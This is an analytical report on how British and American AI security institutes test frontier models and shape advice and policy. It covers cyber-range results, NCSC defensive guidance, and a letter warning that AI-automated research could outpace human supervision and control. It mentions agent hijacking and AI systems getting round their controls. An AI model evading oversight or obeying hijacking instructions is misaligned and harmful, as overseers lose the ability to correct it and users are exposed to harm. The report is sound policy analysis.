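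Government work may still have had some influence. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which UK AISI had been promoting since 2024. A company may also fix a fault because it expects outside testers to find it, and nobody would record that as a government finding. The visible cases therefore probably understate the effect of testing, but they give no reason to think a government could stop a launch by advising against it.

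The release of GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of this advice. OpenAI released the model in September despite the simulated supply-chain attacks that UK AISI had seen in its tests. That may have been reasonable, given the safeguards on the public version. But OpenAI made the decision, and if the institute had disagreed, it could only have said so.

### Whether goodwill softens the advice

An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has a reason not to offend them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI has been highly effective, but they say its access depends on developers' goodwill, which it can no longer take for granted. An institute could soften its criticism without meaning to. Testers who meet a company's engineers every week might come to share their view of which faults are serious, or leave an embarrassing detail out of a public report because the company has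 already fixed the fault. CAISI faces added pressure because its mission includes promoting American technology abroad.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the time of its review of 2025, which says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. This is plausible, since a developer gets skilled testing that it would otherwise have to pay for, and OpenAI says the work builds trust in its systems. But that trust depends on the institute's reputation for being strict, and the public can't easily judge whether it is strict when most of the findings are confidential.

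The institute's behaviour in autumn 2026 is better evidence of its priorities. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, four days after news broke of the White House's request to withhold new models from it. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan confirmed that it was testing the latest models again, it published its investigation of Mythos 5, including its finding of motivated reasoning. Both reports named the model and were unflattering to its developer. If the institute had mainly been trying to protect its access, it would probably have waited to publish them.

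These examples show that the institute is willing to publish criticism, but not what it leaves out. The institutes could make the omissions easier to judge by publishing how many serious faults they reported to each company and how many were still unfixed at launch, which wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack.

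## Advice to ministers, network defenders and the public

A developer that fixes its model after a confidential report protects people only from that model. Another company may soon release a model with the same abilities, perhaps one that anyone can download. The people who run networks, buy software and write laws therefore also need the findings, in a form they can act on. UK AISI tests the models but mostly leaves the advice to others, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security.

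### What the NCSC told organisations

When UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, the NCSC published a companion post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Haigh called the result a significant step up. According to Help Net Security, he wrote that nobody should read it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

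This judgement combines two kinds of evidence. UK AISI showed that a model with a foothold could take over a fairly well-protected simulated network, while the NCSC knows how poorly many real networks are protected. Because of the router error, the test says little about how often a model could get that foothold from outside. Much of Haigh's advice concerns that first step. He told organisations to:

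- cut unnecessary exposure to the internet, keep track of what remains exposed and who owns it, and put systems behind identity checks or a corporate private network;
- repair known flaws within hours instead of days;
- monitor continuously for signs of a break-in, and plan how to isolate systems and recover;
- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, repair or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside;
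- use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack.

Help Net Security notes that this advice largely mirrors what the US agency CISA and others already recommend against attacks by AI agents. The overlap makes sense because an AI attacker needs the same openings as a human one. The main change is speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so such an attacker could finish more than four runs in the three days an organisation might take to respond.

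Fast repairs only fix known flaws, however, and the Astra models developed techniques of their own. Against those, an organisation has to rely on monitoring and on limiting what an intruder can reach. The advice to monitor is sensible, but the test did not show how well monitoring works, because Zero Energy had no security team. Hurried updates can also break equipment that a hospital or factory depends on, and a small firm may have nobody on duty at night to install them.

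Haigh expected open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to arrive during 2027, because UK AISI's work suggested that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Adding that lag to the release dates of the two Astra models gives dates between January and May. UK AISI's own range extended to seven months, with the longest lag on the tests most like Zero Energy, but seven months would still fall within 2027. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

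Ministers had given businesses a similar warning eight months before. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks had always relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do such work. They cited UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

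### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, two days before the Zero Energy results came out, UK AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham of a different danger, that AI companies were using their own models to build the next ones (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on their policies, and his office published all four pages that afternoon.

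The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" but thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives a detailed account of their evidence. It came from three years of the institute's own research and from figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations had shared. The companies' figures show how quickly AI has entered their research:

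| Company | Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research work that Claude leads under human supervision | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Agent work that an average researcher directs each day | about half an eight-hour day | nearly six eight-hour days |

Anthropic reported that AI already plays a substantial part in more than 90% of its research, but that it had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. At OpenAI's public prices, its agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

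These figures are less reliable than they look. OpenAI presumably runs its models for less than it charges customers, so the comparison with pay overstates its spending. The number of hours agents work also doesn't measure how much of the work was useful. Anthropic noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. According to the letter, much of the data came from developers' internal estimates.

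Further automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system develops a more capable successor. Progress that used to take years might then take much less time. The directors thought AI could speed up its own development considerably as early as 2027.

Partial automation is also a problem, because people have limited time to check the work. Suppose a researcher needs ten minutes to check each hour of an agent's work. Four hours of agent work would take 40 minutes to check, but 48 hours of it would take eight hours, leaving no time for anything else. The company would have to check less or give the checking to another AI system. Any faults that the second system missed could affect the next generation of models.

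The directors also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Government testers who first see a model shortly before its launch would learn late what it can do. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, the directors warned in the letter that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If so, governments can't safely wait for a test result to cross a threshold before acting.

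In a blunter passage, the directors wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This leaves open whether the techniques will work. Some lack of evidence is unavoidable, because nobody can test a safeguard on a system that doesn't exist yet. The disagreement is over the burden of proof. The sentence will alarm people who think developers should show that a system is safe before building it, but it will change little for people who want evidence of harm before restricting companies.

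The directors said several things could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. They did not claim to know when AI development would speed up, or by how much. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" to the committee, but his office's release leaves them out and quotes his warning of "a dangerous tipping point".

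IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also traces Burnham's remarks to the institute's finding that AI's time horizon on cyber tasks is doubling faster than before. That trend is good evidence of rapid progress in hacking but only indirect evidence about AI research, where success is harder to check and an experiment can take weeks.

### What the government did next

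The institute's main proposal was a set of voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. It planned to publish drafts within weeks. Developers currently decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within their own limits.

Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit Britain will host on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails for the compact:

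- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham told MPs that waiting for the Manchester summit would be too late. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

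None of these measures requires a developer to do anything. The directors had written that outside checks were often impossible, and Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. A compact could eventually do more, but most leading developers are American, and an agreement without the United States would leave out the companies whose research worried the institute most. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an AP report, contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

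### Warnings about Chinese models

Assessments of Chinese models by CAISI, the American centre, led to a broader warning than the British findings did. After CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's findings justify more limited advice that depends on how someone uses a model.

Hijacking matters most to people who connect an agent to their email or files. DeepSeek's agents were much easier to hijack than American ones, which is a good reason not to use them for such work. The risk of hijacking matters much less to a researcher who runs the model on an isolated computer to summarise her own documents. A model that obeys malicious requests endangers other people more than its user. A rule against all Chinese models would soon be out of date, since none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the Chinese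 model GLM-5.2 worked.

Many users will care more about what happens to the information they type in. CAISI tested downloaded copies on servers it controlled, so its tests can't show what DeepSeek does with data from its own app. Governments had acted on that kind of concern before CAISI published its first assessment in September 2025. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and a month later Australia barred it from government devices. CAISI's assessment may have strengthened the case for such bans.

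CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, on testing models before agencies buy them. This could give a test result practical consequences without a new law, because a company with an insecure model could lose a large customer. An agency can also ask for models to be tested on the job it has in mind instead of relying on a general ranking. But an official could download a free Chinese model without triggering a test, so agencies still need rules about what their staff may install.

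### Private briefings and public reports

Much of the advice never becomes public. When the British institute changed its name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's government partners. They included the NCSC, the Home Office, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which would help to assess the risks posed by frontier AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute working with the security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats. In the United States, the TRAINS taskforce brings findings to the military and intelligence agencies.

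Some of this advice has to be secret. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the institute, pointed out that only governments can run evaluations that need very sensitive knowledge. An official who learns exactly which step of an attack a model makes easier can protect that step, but publishing the same detail would help attackers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the advice was good or whether ministers followed it.

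The public gets findings more often than instructions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, and UK AISI wrote in its introduction that policymakers, industry leaders and the public all need to understand the pace of AI development. The government stressed when the report came out that it does not aim to make policy recommendations.

This restraint probably has several causes. The founding paper gave the institute the job of building evidence on which governments could base policy, and the trends report does that. Tests also can't settle most policy questions. They can show that a model answers biology questions better than people with doctorates, but a minister deciding whether to restrict it also has to consider medical research, the cost to companies and what other countries will do. Officials usually give ministers advice on such decisions in private. A public recommendation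 that ministers rejected would embarrass them, and companies that disliked a recommendation could reduce the institute's access to their models.

This approach leaves readers to work out for themselves what to do, or to wait for someone else to tell them. The separation between results and advice has also weakened. The directors' letter of 29 November, which they published, gave the Prime Minister a forecast and a plan for new standards as well as results.

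### Did the evaluations change policy?

Several British and American measures followed evaluations, but the timing alone doesn't show that the evaluations caused them. Better evidence would be that the decision-makers cited the findings and that nothing else at the time explains the decision as well.

| Measure | Link to an evaluation | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter to British businesses, April 2026 | Ministers quoted UK AISI's finding on Mythos | Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos |
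| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Officials were considering rules similar to the British approach | Alarm at the flaws that Mythos found |
| £500 million in the UK Budget, partly for testing AI and cyber defence | Private briefings possible, no public link | Growing concern about cyber-attacks |
| AI Cabinet Committee, November 2026 | Burnham cited the institute's letter when he announced it | An attack on a government department days earlier |
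| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | None for the original bill | The government had promised it in July 2024 |
| NCSC advice, December 2026 | The NCSC published it alongside the Zero Energy results | Existing advice on AI agents |

The evidence of influence is strongest for advice. Haigh would hardly have published that post, in those terms, without Zero Energy. Kendall and Jarvis would probably have written to businesses anyway, since Anthropic had already announced how many flaws Mythos could find, but the institute's tests meant they didn't have to rely on the company's claims. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, recalls that the Chancellor also told banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos uncovered thousands of unknown flaws. The company's discovery seems to have been the main reason for that warning.

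The November letter has a stronger rival explanation, a cyber-attack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline the week before Burnham spoke to the committee. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The attack is enough to explain these orders without any evaluation. It also explains an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that commits ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

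Burnham also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Attacks may well have risen sharply, but organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI after a year of news about it.

The letter came too late to explain the £500 million. The release of 1 December, two days after the letter, describes the money as already in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Earlier private briefings could have influenced the Budget, but no public record shows that they did. Burnham had also been interested in the subject for months. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table, and in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September he committed Britain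 to working towards standards for the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute presented its October advice on best practice as part of delivering that commitment, so in that case the evaluators were following a direction set by the politician.

Some decisions have been made with little regard to tests, including the US export controls on Mythos and Fable, if Transformer's account is right. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken to Burnham two days earlier, but a company wouldn't plan such a delay that quickly without reasons of its own.

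Evaluations have mostly changed how urgently officials speak and how confidently they describe a threat. So far, no British or American law has clearly resulted from a government test of an AI model, which isn't surprising, since the institutes are three years old and laws take a long time to pass. Evaluations may also prevent bad decisions, for example by showing that a frightening claim is wrong, but that kind of influence leaves little evidence.

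### Who holds the institute to account

UK AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer to Parliament for what it does. In his February 2025 letter about the new name, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about its work. Select committees can question officials and ministers. The November letter was published on the day Burnham gave evidence, which let MPs see what he had relied on. This oversight depends a good deal on cooperation. In September the Business and Trade Committee had to complain before it could settle a date with the institute's director.

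In her September letter to Narayan, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what ministers had discussed with developers about AI systems that get round their controls, and how confident ministers were that companies test their models thoroughly before release. She also raised the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister and chair of the research agency ARIA, to a global lobbying role. Her questions about testing are difficult for ministers to answer honestly, because an answer would rely partly on confidential findings and partly on information that only the companies have.

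When the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. According to LBC, Burnham replied that AI poses risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office called the institute the best-funded in the world and pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. These are fair points in the institute's favour, but they don't explain what the government would do if a company withheld a model again.

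Critics also want the governing Labour Party to keep its 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues that the case for this in 2024 relied heavily on abilities that AI might have one day, and that Mythos now has them. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed going further, with a law against trying to build AI smarter than humans, enforced by the institute as regulator. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should see exactly what data goes into the models and consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

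The institute responds that it is not trying to impose requirements and can contribute more by helping the industry develop good practice. This fits with its reliance on companies for information, since they might show less to a body that could fine them. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, wanted a larger role for government. He told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute said in November that companies still decide which test results are acceptable.

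In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, while in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute has been good at finding out what models can do and at warning people who are willing to listen, but it was never equipped to make a company stop.

Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute check models while a separate regulator penalises companies that refuse the checks. Britain could divide the work in the same way instead of turning UK AISI into a regulator. UK AISI's testers could then keep a cooperative relationship with companies, but companies would still know that anything they showed the testers might reach the regulator. Ministers would therefore have to decide what information the two bodies could share.
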